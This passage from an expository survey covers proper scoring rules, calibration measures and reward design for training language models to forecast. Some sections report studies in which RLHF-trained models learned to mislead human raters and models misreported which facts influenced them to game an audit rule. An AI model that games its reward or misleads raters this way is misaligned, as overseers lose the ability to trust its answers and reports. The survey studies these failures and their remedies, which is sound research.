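Researchers can set a language model's reward, train copies of the same model on different rewards and compare the results, whereas they can only infer what motivates a television forecaster or a bank economist. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

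### What a reward for right answers leaves out

For questions with checkable answers, the standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This is a decision reward, because the user acts by adopting the answer, and the value of doing so depends on whether the answer is right. Suppose a developer asks a model which of three candidates will win an election, and the model assigns them probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25%. Its expected reward is highest if it names the first. If the developer also asks for a confidence level, the expected reward is the same whether the model reports 45% or 99%.

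This reward also discourages the model from admitting ignorance. "I don't know" scores 0, while a guess with a 2% chance of being right scores 0.02 on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks reward guessing in this way, which helps explain why models state falsehoods confidently.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, consider a model that earns 1 for a right answer, loses *λ* for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. If its answer has a probability *c* of being right, answering earns it on average

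*c* − *λ*(1 − *c*)

The expected score for answering is above zero when *c* is greater than *λ*/(1 + *λ*). A penalty of 1 therefore sets the threshold for answering at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. A developer who wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above *t* can set the penalty for each mistake at *t*/(1 − *t*). Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the question.

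With a single fixed penalty, the model only has to judge whether its confidence is above or below one threshold. If the penalty varies from question to question, the model needs a more precise estimate of its confidence. Suppose the developer spreads the threshold *t* evenly between 0 and 1, and rescales the rewards to 1 − *t* for a right answer and −*t* for a wrong one, which leaves each threshold unchanged. The calculation that derives the Brier score from a crowd of growers then applies. If the model acts on a confidence of *q*, its average reward is [1 − (1 − *q*)²]/2 when its answer is right and −*q*²/2 when it is wrong. Doubling these gives a score that developers already use to train language models to state their confidence.

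### Rewarding the stated confidence too

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained models on questions drawn from the news, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model gives one answer and the probability *q* that it is right. The researchers compared three rewards on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The last column of the table shows the expected reward when an answer has a probability *c* of being right and the model reports that probability honestly.

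| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Expected reward if honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | *c* |
| Brier only | 1 − (1 − *q*)² | −*q*² | *c*² |
| Accuracy and Brier | 2 − (1 − *q*)² | −*q*² | *c* + *c*² |

The "Brier only" version already includes one point for a right answer. Without that point, a model could get a perfect score by giving a nonsense answer with 0% confidence. The same bonus led the fruit grower's adviser to recommend the crop with the best chance of success instead of the most predictable one.

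Training on accuracy alone left the model badly overconfident. Its average Brier reward was below zero, so it would have scored higher by stating 0% confidence every time. An answer with stated confidence *q* and a chance *c* of being right earns 2*qc* − *q*² on average, which is negative only if *q* is more than twice *c*. So on at least some questions, the model's stated confidence must have been more than double its chance of being right.

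The Brier reward improved accuracy and calibration, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its attempts. This is because a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth only 0.01 under the formula *c*², so the model gains little by looking for one. With the extra point for accuracy, the same guess is worth 0.11. The combined reward cut "Unknown" to about 4% of attempts and raised accuracy further, while the Brier score stayed about the same. The model still has an incentive to state its confidence honestly, because the extra point doesn't depend on the confidence it states.

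The comparison used only 207 questions, all based on articles from one newspaper. Chandak and colleagues then trained their final model on about 52,000 questions with the combined reward, plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions with the Brier score alone. Its calibration improved on new forecasting questions and on all three benchmarks of factual and academic questions they tested. Training a model to give calibrated probabilities about the news therefore seems to improve its calibration somewhat on other subjects.

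### Five proper scores, five different models

Every strictly proper score has the same best forecast, so with unlimited data and a perfect training method the choice between them wouldn't matter. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters in practice. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, using a different score as the reward in each training run. At each step the model made eight forecasts per question, and training favoured those that scored better than the group's average.

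Two of the scores come from the family in which α and β set the weight on each decision threshold. Beta(2,8) puts most of the weight on low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) concentrates it near 50%. The table gives the results on 965 new questions. The last column gives each model's Beta(8,8) score, and lower numbers are better in every column.

| Score used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Beta(8,8) penalty |
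|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.1297 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.1093 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.1078 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.1094 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.1107 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.1113 |

Training on Beta(8,8) barely improved calibration, probably because this score gives a decision at a threshold of 10% less than a thousandth of the weight of one at 50%. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, and the trained models gave many low probabilities. A model trained on Beta(8,8) gets almost no extra reward for distinguishing a 5% chance from a 15% chance, so training on this score is almost like training on a single decision.

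That does not fully explain the result, because the model also came last among the five trained models on the score it was trained on. Its training seems to have gone less well, perhaps because the score gave too weak a signal to learn from, or by chance. The model also wrote by far the longest answers, averaging about 2,700 tokens (word fragments), compared with about 450 for the model trained on the logarithmic score. Turtel and colleagues did not test why the model did poorly.

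They trained only one model per score for the main comparison, so luck could explain some of the differences. To see how much results vary, they trained three models on the logarithmic score and three on the Brier score. Calibration error ranged from 0.031 to 0.063 for the logarithmic score and from 0.059 to 0.073 for the Brier score. The gap between Beta(8,8) and the logarithmic score is larger than the spread within either set of three, but the differences among the other four scores could easily be noise.

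Across these repeated runs, the models trained on the logarithmic score had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651) than those trained on the Brier score itself (0.1662), so matching the training reward to the final test brought no visible benefit. A statistical breakdown of their errors suggested that the models trained on the Brier score extracted more relevant information, while those trained on the logarithmic score had less bias and less random variation. Turtel and colleagues point out that low variation matters most to someone who acts on a single forecast, since averaging several can remove much of the noise.

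### How the training algorithm can change the target

A developer can choose a strictly proper score and still train the model to misreport. These studies use a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *ALPHABET* that this division can change which probability the model learns to state.

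Suppose that an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model's forecasts cluster closely around 70%. If the event happens, the Brier penalty is (1 − *p*)², and small differences between forecasts change it in proportion to 1 − *p*, or 0.3. If the event doesn't happen, the penalty is *p*², and the same differences change it in proportion to *p*, or 0.7. Dividing by the spread therefore magnifies what the model learns when the event happens, relative to when it doesn't. Under the formula that Ye and colleagues derive, the target probability becomes

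(0.7/0.3) ÷ (0.7/0.3 + 0.3/0.7) ≈ 84%

As the forecasts rise towards 84%, the target rises further, so the model becomes more and more overconfident. The logarithmic score gives the same result. Subtracting the group's average without dividing leaves the target at 70%.

With more than two possible outcomes, the division can exaggerate the probabilities, flatten them or shift them between outcomes. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, it worsened the forecasts' scores but hardly changed how often the outcome given the highest probability was correct, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Chandak and colleagues left the division out, as did Turtel and colleagues.

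### Rewards from bets

A developer could also reward a forecasting model according to how much money a bettor makes using its forecasts. What the model learns would depend on how the bettor chooses the stakes. The simple bettor in Prophet Arena always stakes one dollar, so changing a forecast affects the reward only if the forecast crosses the market price.

Suppose instead that the bettor follows the Kelly criterion, a rule that makes his wealth grow fastest in the long run if the forecasts are right. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 50 cents. On a forecast of 60% he stakes a fifth of his money, and on a forecast of 100% he stakes all of it. If the true chance is 60%, his results are as follows:

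| Forecast | Wealth multiplied by, if the event happens | Wealth multiplied by, if not | Average profit | Average logarithm of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 4% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 12% | −0.08 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 20% | −∞ |

If the reward is average profit, the model does best by claiming certainty, although this would ruin the bettor four times in ten. If the reward is the logarithm of the multiplier, the model does best by forecasting honestly. The multiplier equals the forecast probability of what happened divided by its market price, so the reward is the logarithmic score minus an amount that doesn't depend on the forecast. A trading reward can therefore strongly favour exaggeration if the developer counts profit, or be strictly proper if the developer counts the effect of profit on long-run growth.

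This result is about incentives, and all the training studies above rewarded accuracy instead of profit. M6, a financial forecasting competition, provides some evidence that the two differ. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition highlighted the distinction between predictive skill and profitable decisions. This doesn't show how training on profit would affect a language model's calibration.

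### Rewards from readers

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, developed a way to train a model on how its writing affects readers. They wanted its paragraphs to include statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance" so that a doctor, for example, could weigh several possible diagnoses. Ideally, they would have rewarded the model for the results of readers' decisions. But it is hard to trace how a paragraph affects a later decision and its outcome, so they rewarded the model for readers' forecasts instead.

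Band and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model summarised them. If 90% of the paragraphs gave the same answer to a question, the summary stated that answer with matching confidence. They then trained the model to write such summaries directly. In the second stage, a simulated reader used the model's paragraph to give probabilities for the possible answers to a related question. The model's reward was the logarithmic score of those probabilities.

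Band and colleagues called this stage "decision-based" reinforcement learning, but the reward was a strictly proper score of the reader's forecast, not the payoff of a decision. It therefore rewarded the model for conveying the whole probability accurately. They measured calibration by comparing readers' confidence with how often they were right. Readers using this model were much better calibrated than readers using one trained to be factually correct, and about as accurate. The result held for both human and simulated readers, and it extended to science questions and short biographies.

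The model learned from a simulated reader that mostly just extracted the stated probabilities, and Band and colleagues asked their test readers to ignore what they already knew. If readers discounted the model's confidence, this reward would favour exaggerated confidence, like the confidence that Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted.

### Rewards from human approval

Developers more often train models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions become the reward. Approving an answer is a decision, but the reward depends only on the approval, so a wrong answer that persuades the rater gets the same reward as a right one.

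In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models for approval on reading-comprehension and programming problems, then asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. People were more likely to judge answers correct after the models were trained, although the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. The experiment measured people's errors, not the calibration of any stated probability. People might have caught more of the mistakes with more time.

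The evidence on calibration is more mixed. Band and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 finding that models trained on human feedback tend to be poorly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but add that a simple rescaling of the probabilities fixes this. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that the confidence such models state in words is often better calibrated than their internal word probabilities. Training on human feedback can therefore distort the probabilities a model gives without destroying the information behind them.

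### Whether models act on their stated confidence

A well-calibrated probability is of little use if the model ignores it when deciding what to do. Wang and colleagues told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged up to 100, and let them answer or abstain. The hardest questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems. The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty.

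GPT-5-nano, for example, stated an average confidence of 51% on these questions. At a penalty of 10, the threshold for answering is 91%, so it should have declined most of them. When the penalty was 10 or more, its choices agreed with the threshold rule only 19% of the time. On a scale adjusted for the penalty, it averaged −0.69, while declining every question would have scored 0. Using a simple program to decide whether to answer, by comparing the model's stated confidence with the threshold, would have raised its score to −0.004. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

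Wang and colleagues also found that the models' stated confidence stayed flat as the penalties rose, which they describe as a lack of cost-awareness. That seems to be the right behaviour for confidence, because a penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right. The problem with the stated confidence was its inaccuracy. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89% on the hardest questions, with a calibration error of 0.50, so even with the threshold program it would have scored −0.17. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

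The penalties that a model's decisions imply for different outcomes can also differ from the penalties it describes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave models medical cases and asked separately for the probability of a disease and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then worked out which penalties would best explain the decisions. If a model that never defers diagnoses the disease whenever its stated probability is above 20%, it acts as if missing a case were four times as bad as a false alarm.

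Depending on the model, between 61% and 82% of decisions fitted the inferred costs. When Yamin and colleagues used the costs that the models said they would apply, only 24% to 60% fitted. The comparison favours the inferred costs, since the researchers chose them to match the same decisions. But the low figures suggest that users shouldn't rely on the models' own descriptions of their costs. The models became more consistent when the prompt included the probability they had stated earlier, with between 85% and 100% of decisions fitting a newly inferred set of costs.

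### When the stakes change the forecast

Changing the stakes of a decision should affect the action a model chooses but not the probability it estimates. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* that small language models often change both. In one case, a student entered university with a modest score and failed every course in the first year. The model first estimates the chance that he will drop out. In a fresh conversation, it gets the same facts, along with a cost of 100 for giving unneeded academic support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who then leaves. It gives the probability again and decides whether to intervene. The best rule is to intervene if the probability is above 100/1,100, or about 9%.

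The researchers built 200 cases from 20 public datasets and combined them with five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing the decision. They tested six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. A model's answers vary even when the question stays the same, so the researchers averaged five initial estimates and adjusted the measured shift for random variation.

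When the models gave a probability and an action without reasoning first, introducing the costs shifted the probability by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points more than chance would explain. The measure ignores direction, so it can't show whether the models raised the probability when missing the event became more costly, as a forecaster trying to prompt action would. Between a quarter and a half of the decisions also contradicted the probability the model had just stated.

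To correct this, the researchers fine-tuned each model on examples that paired a probability with an action. The probability was the model's own estimate from before it saw any costs, and the action was whichever one had the lower expected cost under that estimate. This is the reverse of decision-focused learning, because the training keeps the prediction fixed and teaches the model how to decide from it.

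After this training, the excess shift fell to between 2 and 12 percentage points. The improvement carried over well to new descriptions of the decision but less well to new subjects, where the shift was two to three times as large as on familiar ones. By contrast, what the models learned about applying the costs carried over well to new subjects, but they still contradicted their own probabilities in 16% to 43% of decisions when the test used a type of payoff that was not in training.

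A second version of the training taught the models to write out the calculation before acting. On familiar descriptions, three of the six models went against their own stated probabilities in fewer than 2% of their decisions. The smaller models improved several-fold. But when the payoffs took an unfamiliar form, some models made worse decisions after this training than with ordinary step-by-step prompting.

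Yamin and colleagues also tested whether models can detect when they lack the information to justify a decision. In half of the cases, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Without training or step-by-step reasoning, the models identified which costs were present only 11% to 43% of the time. Training raised this to 85% to 99.7%, but models made worse decisions when they had to check for missing costs and decide in the same response. Most models did best when one trained copy checked the information and passed complete cases to another copy, which made the decision.

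This training does not make the probabilities accurate, because its target was each model's original estimate, whether or not that estimate matched what happened. The researchers did not measure calibration. A model that wrongly gives every student a 5% chance of dropping out could get a perfect score on the stability test. A developer would need to train the forecasts for accuracy first, then teach the model to preserve them when the stakes change.

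### Misreporting when the payoff is visible

Language models will also misreport if someone shows them that misreporting raises their reward and tells them to maximise it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, using reports about reasons instead of forecasts. A model answers a question and states, from 0 to 1, how much each fact in the question influenced its answer. A checker tests some of these claims by changing one fact at a time and measuring how often the answer changes. The model's penalty is the squared difference between the claim and the observed frequency.

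This is a strictly proper score if the checker chooses what to test without looking at the report. But suppose he runs more of his tests on facts the model calls important. If changing a fact alters the answer half of the time, the honest claim is 0.5. With three trials, the observed frequency will be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even the honest claim gets an average penalty of 0.083. A model that claims that nothing influenced it avoids both the tests and the penalty. As with the grower's pears and plums, the report determines which claims are scored.

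Zhang and colleagues gave five commercial models a list of possible reports, with the expected reward shown beside each one. The models overwhelmingly chose to claim that nothing mattered when the tests depended on the report, and to report truthfully when the tests were independent of it. They responded to the incentive much less when the rewards were not shown. Over repeated rounds with feedback, their reports moved in the direction the incentive favoured, though again less strongly.

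The strongest result shows that models will follow an instruction to pick the option with the highest reward shown, even when that means giving a false report. It is little evidence of whether they would misreport without such an instruction. Their weaker response without a table suggests that they don't reliably work out such incentives for themselves, though a more capable model might. Reinforcement learning can also reward misreporting in a model that hasn't worked out the incentive.

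The remedy resembles the one for decision markets. If the checker uses a tenth of his tests on facts chosen regardless of the report, staying silent about a fact no longer guarantees that it will go untested. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations of an agent that always maximised its reward, this change made about 98% of the agent's claims truthful, compared with 63% when every test depended on the report.

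## Forecasts that serve many decisions at once

A national weather service issues the same frost forecast to thousands of growers and can't train a separate model for each. A company that sells a diagnostic model to many hospitals is in a similar position. Both need forecasts that all their users can safely rely on as stated, even though the same error harms some users more than others.

A good average score doesn't guarantee this. Suppose frost comes on half of all nights, and a forecaster always says 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time. Her Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. Given the constant forecast, a grower who can protect his crop for 10 would do so every night. With her forecasts, he leaves it unprotected on half the nights, frost comes on a fifth of those, and his mean cost rises from 10 to 15. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and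 colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent example and proves that, for every bounded proper score, some user can lose in this way.

Full calibration protects every user, because nobody can gain by treating a calibrated "30%" as some other number. Small calibration errors do limited harm. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when payoffs are between −1 and 1, a user's average regret, compared with acting on the base rate, is at most four times the expected calibration error.

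Calibration takes far more data when there are many possible outcomes. A frost forecast rounded to the nearest 10% can take 11 values, so a few years of records are enough to check each one. A model that divides its probability among seven skin conditions in steps of 10% can give 8,008 different forecasts, and checking each against 100 patients would take about 800,000 patients. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) states that the data needed to calibrate an existing model without making it less accurate grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

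### Calibration for a limited set of decisions

Most users choose among a few actions, so many differences between forecasts don't matter to them. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, therefore proposed decision calibration, the condition that Tang and colleagues later applied to persuasive forecasts. For a user whose best response to a forecast *p* is *a*\*(*p*), the errors must average out to zero within each group of cases that leads to the same action:

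E[(*o* − *p*) × 1{*a*\*(*p*) = *a*}] = 0 for every action *a*

where *o* is the outcome and 1{…} equals 1 when the forecast leads the user to action *a*, and 0 otherwise. With several possible outcomes, *o* and *p* are lists of numbers and the condition applies to each entry.

Under this condition, a user can't do better by responding to the forecasts as some other covered user would, and the average loss she calculates from the forecasts is the one she will incur. The second assurance may be as useful as the first to a hospital that never learns what happened to many of its patients.

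Zhao and colleagues' correction algorithm starts with any existing model:

1. Search for the user whose groups contain the largest average errors.
2. In each of that user's groups, calculate how far the outcomes differ from the forecasts on average.
3. Add that difference to every forecast in the group, keeping the results between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat until no user's groups have a total error above a chosen tolerance *ε*.

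In a hypothetical case, protecting a crop costs one grower 20 and another 70. Three kinds of evening are equally common.

| | Mild evenings | Cool evenings | Cold evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often frost follows | 30% | 46% | 65% |
| Original forecast | 10% | 50% | 85% |
| After the first correction | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| After the second correction | 34% | 42% | 65% |

The first grower's groups have the larger errors. He leaves the sprinklers off on mild evenings, when the forecast is 20 points too low, and protects on other evenings, when it is 12 points too high on average. After the first correction, he protects every night, and the average forecast matches the overall frequency of frost, 47%. The second grower still protects on cold evenings, when the forecast is now 8 points too high, and does nothing on other evenings, when it is 4 points too low on average. After the second correction,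 the second grower never protects, and the forecasts satisfy the condition for both growers.

With the corrected forecasts, the first grower's mean cost falls from 23.3 to 20 and the second's from 48.7 to 47. The growers would have expected to pay only 16.7 and 43.3 based on the original forecasts, but with the corrected ones their expected costs equal their actual mean costs.

The forecasts for mild and cool evenings are still wrong by 4 points. A third grower, whose protection costs 32, would pay for it on mild evenings to avoid an expected loss of only 30. To prevent this, the algorithm would have to include him. For a yes-or-no event, including a grower with every possible threshold would amount to requiring full calibration. The advantage of requiring less than full calibration is much greater when there are many possible outcomes. In that case, Zhao and colleagues cover every possible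 set of payoffs but limit the number of actions to *K*.

Each correction reduces the squared error, so the process has to end. It takes at most on the order of *K*/*ε*² rounds, and the data required grow only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes. On photographs of seven skin conditions, about five rounds brought a hospital's expected losses much closer to its actual ones, but the decisions improved only slightly. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the benefit was smaller and the corrections were more likely to overfit.

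### Acting on partly calibrated forecasts

A user may have to act on forecasts that meet an even weaker condition. Kiyani and colleagues ask how such a user should act to get the best result he can guarantee, given what he knows about the forecasts' errors.

Suppose Ruth's forecasts of 50% and 10% are equally common, and the grower whose protection costs 20 knows only that they are right on average. If he takes them at face value, he expects a mean cost of 15. But frost might follow 60% of her "10%" forecasts and none of her "50%" forecasts, in which case his mean cost would be 40. Protecting every night guarantees a cost of 20, the lowest that any policy can guarantee.

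If a decision maker knows that a forecaster's predictions are decision calibrated for him, he should act as if they were correct. His average loss will then be exactly what the forecasts imply. No other policy can guarantee a lower loss, because the forecasts might all be exactly right, in which case acting on them is the best policy. For this kind of user, full calibration adds nothing to decision calibration.

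Kiyani and colleagues also derive a cautious rule from a condition that many models meet without extra work. If a network's last layer is linear and its training has minimised squared error, its errors on the training distribution are uncorrelated with its forecasts. On two datasets, the cautious rule did better than best response when the researchers altered the data in ways this condition allows, and only slightly worse when they left the data unchanged.

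### Protecting every user at once

U-calibration bounds the regret of every user without a list of users or a limit on their actions. For forecasts *p*₁ to *p*ₜ and outcomes *o*₁ to *o*ₜ, Kleinberg and colleagues define the error as

UCal = max over *S* of [Σ *S*(*p*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ) − Σ *S*(*b*, *o*ᵢ)]

Here *b* is the base rate over the whole period, and *S* ranges over all proper scores between −1 and 1, written as penalties. Because each user's payoff is a proper score, UCal is the largest regret of any user compared with someone who knew the base rate from the start. Every proper score is a mixture of threshold decisions, so checking one threshold at a time gives UCal to within a factor of two.

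A forecaster can do well on this measure without being calibrated. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and she forecasts slightly more than 50% before each rainy day and slightly less before each dry one, never giving the same number twice. Her expected calibration error is about 50%, because each number is compared with only one outcome, but nobody who uses her forecasts does worse than they would with a constant forecast of 50%.

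Kleinberg and colleagues' method keeps UCal to the order of √*T* over *T* forecasts, whatever the outcomes, so making four times as many forecasts halves the bound on average regret. A standard method for full calibration needs eight times as many to halve its bound, and a 2021 result by Qiao and Valiant shows that no method for full calibration can match the √*T* rate. The gap widens as the number of possible outcomes grows. With seven possible outcomes, U-calibration still needs four times as many forecasts to halve the bound, while the standard calibration methods need 256 times as many. The guarantee for several outcomes is slightly weaker, because it limits each user's expected regret instead of the expected regret of whichever user turns out to have the most.

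But the base rate is a low standard. The grower who would pay 20 a night by always protecting knows he won't pay much more than that, but he isn't guaranteed the lower cost of 15 that he would get with Ruth's forecasts.

### Competing with the best rule

Omniprediction sets a higher standard. A grower might use a simple rule, such as protecting whenever the evening temperature is below 3 degrees, and the best rule for him depends on his costs. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, asked for one model whose forecasts would let every user do about as well as the best rule in some class. For every loss in a chosen family, the requirement is

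average loss from acting on the forecasts ≤ average loss of the best rule in the class + *ε*

A model trained for a single loss usually can't serve many decisions at once. In an example adapted from the omnipredictors paper, a harvest fails completely 40% of the time and otherwise yields between 80 and 100 boxes, all equally likely. A model that minimises squared error forecasts the mean, 54 boxes, while one that minimises absolute error forecasts the median, about 83. Knowing one of these numbers isn't enough to work out the other. An omnipredictor gives probabilities, which each user turns into an action with a fixed formula, without going back to the data.

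Gopalan and colleagues build such forecasts through multicalibration, which means calibrating them within many overlapping groups of cases. Their method needs a learning algorithm that can find a rule somewhat better than guessing whenever the class of rules contains a reasonably good one. Their theorem covers convex losses that don't change too steeply. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later theorem that also covers non-convex losses and requires only overall calibration and multiaccuracy. Multiaccuracy means that forecasts are right on average within each group.

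The difficulty of serving many losses at once depends on the losses and on the class of rules. For one family of convex losses, *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) gives a bound under which halving the error takes about 50 times as much data. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) gives an algorithm that needs close to the minimum amount of data possible for the class of rules. When forecasts arrive one at a time, serving many losses adds surprisingly little regret. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) cites methods whose total regret is of the order of √(*T* log(*FL*)), ignoring smaller factors, for *F* rules and *L* losses. With 1,000 rules, going from one loss to 1,000 raises that bound by only about 40%.

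| Property | Users covered | They do about as well as | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full calibration | Everyone | Any other way of responding to the same forecasts | Data grow exponentially with the number of outcomes |
| Decision calibration | Everyone with up to *K* actions | Responding as any other covered user would | Data grow polynomially with actions and outcomes |
| U-calibration | Everyone with bounded payoffs | Taking the best single action every time | Average regret falls as 1/√*T* |
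| Omniprediction | Everyone whose loss is in the family | The best rule in the class | Depends on the class and the losses |

*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that an omnipredictor's forecasts can be biased, with an average that differs from the base rate. Suppose frost comes on 30% of nights, and a forecaster who knows exactly when says 100% on frosty nights and 20% on mild ones. Her forecasts average 44%, but each is closer to the truth than 30% is, so no grower who uses them does worse than with the best constant rule. If the class contains only constant rules, she fully meets the standard for omniprediction.

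### Small errors at the threshold

Smooth calibration error treats nearly equal forecasts as nearly the same, but users may still suffer from the small differences between them. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, a forecaster gives a 50.01% chance of rain on days that turn out dry and 49.99% on days that turn out wet. Her smooth calibration error is about 0.01%, but someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% is wrong every day.

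Hartline and colleagues address this by adding random noise to each forecast before anyone acts on it. With noise of up to 1 percentage point in either direction, the umbrella carrier is right 49.5% of the time, almost as often as with a constant forecast of 50%. More noise hides more of these errors but also blurs useful distinctions. If the forecasts are within *ε* of a calibrated set on average, the best amount of noise leaves a loss of order √*ε*, and they prove that no other way of adjusting the forecasts afterwards can guarantee a smaller loss. A developer who cares about decisions can therefore get a better guarantee by training the model for them directly than by making it smoothly calibrated and then adding noise.

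*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to comparisons with any nearby set of forecasts, calibrated or not, as long as noise is added to those forecasts too.

Users can also protect themselves by rounding. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that no calibration measure can both limit the losses of people who act on exact forecasts and reliably approach zero for a calibrated forecaster as the sample grows. If every forecast is a different number, each has only one outcome, which isn't enough to tell whether a forecast of 43.7% was right. Rounding puts many forecasts in the same group. With 1,000 records, a simple version rounds each forecast down to a multiple of 10%. The paper's own measure uses softer boundaries and needs close to the fewest possible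 records. The drawback of rounding down is that a user with a threshold of 25% will treat a forecast of 29% as 20%, which is below the threshold.

### Calibration measures that reward misreporting

These measures are useful for checking forecasts, but rewarding a forecaster for scoring well on them can make her less honest. They can reward her for always forecasting the base rate, and if she sees outcomes as she goes, she can also misreport later forecasts to hide earlier bad luck. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second problem with an example from earlier work.

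Suppose frost has a 50% chance on each of the first 100 nights, is impossible on the next 100 and is certain on the last 100, and the forecaster knows this. She says 50% on each of the first 100 nights, and frost comes on 55 of them. If she forecasts honestly on the remaining nights, her expected calibration error is about 1.7 percentage points. If she instead says 50% on ten of the nights when she knows there will be no frost, then frost has followed 55 of her 110 forecasts of 50%, and her error is zero. The original grower runs his sprinklers unnecessarily on those ten nights.

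A truthful measure gives the lowest expected error to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. This isn't enough to make it useful, because a measure that is always zero is also truthful, as *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) points out. A useful measure must also be complete, meaning that the error of calibrated forecasts vanishes as the sample grows, and sound, meaning that the error of miscalibrated forecasts doesn't. The Brier score is truthful but not complete, because an honest forecaster's score stays well above zero when outcomes are uncertain.

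*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* proposes a measure that meets all three requirements when the outcomes are independent and the forecaster sees none of them until she has finished forecasting. The measure splits the forecasts into those below a cut-off and those above it, adds up the differences between forecast and outcome in each group, and squares each total. Its value is the sum of the two squares, divided by *T*² and averaged over all cut-offs between 0 and 1.

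The expected square of each group's total has two parts, one from the forecaster's bias and one from chance. Because the method doesn't divide by the group's size, the chance parts add up to the same amount however the forecasts are grouped. The forecaster can therefore reduce her expected error only by reducing her bias. Over *T* nights, Ruth's honest forecasts of 50% and 10% have an expected error of 0.17/*T*, and a constant forecast of 30% has 0.21/*T*. These are their Brier scores divided by *T*, so both approach zero as *T* grows, as a calibration measure should.

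Gokul and colleagues prove that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful if the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. After a sufficiently unlucky run, she can always improve her score by misreporting. They construct a very nearly truthful measure by subtracting an allowance for chance from an ordinary calibration measure, setting negative results to zero, and adding a small multiple of the Brier score.

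A measure that protects every user is harder to make truthful. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, show that a forecaster can lower her U-calibration error by exaggerating her uncertainty. She would have no reason to misreport if she were rewarded with any one user's payoff, but U-calibration error depends on the worst-off user, who is picked after the outcomes are known. Qiao and Zhao also prove that any complete measure that bounds every user's regret can be far from truthful. The conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities vary slightly at random, so that they rarely fall exactly on a user's threshold. Under their own measure, honest forecasts then have an expected error within a modest factor of the lowest possible. This measure takes random subsets of the forecasts, finds the largest total error among forecasts below any cut-off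 in each subset, and averages the results.

The safer arrangement seems to be to pay forecasters by a strictly proper score and keep calibration measures for audits.

### Learning a score from users' results

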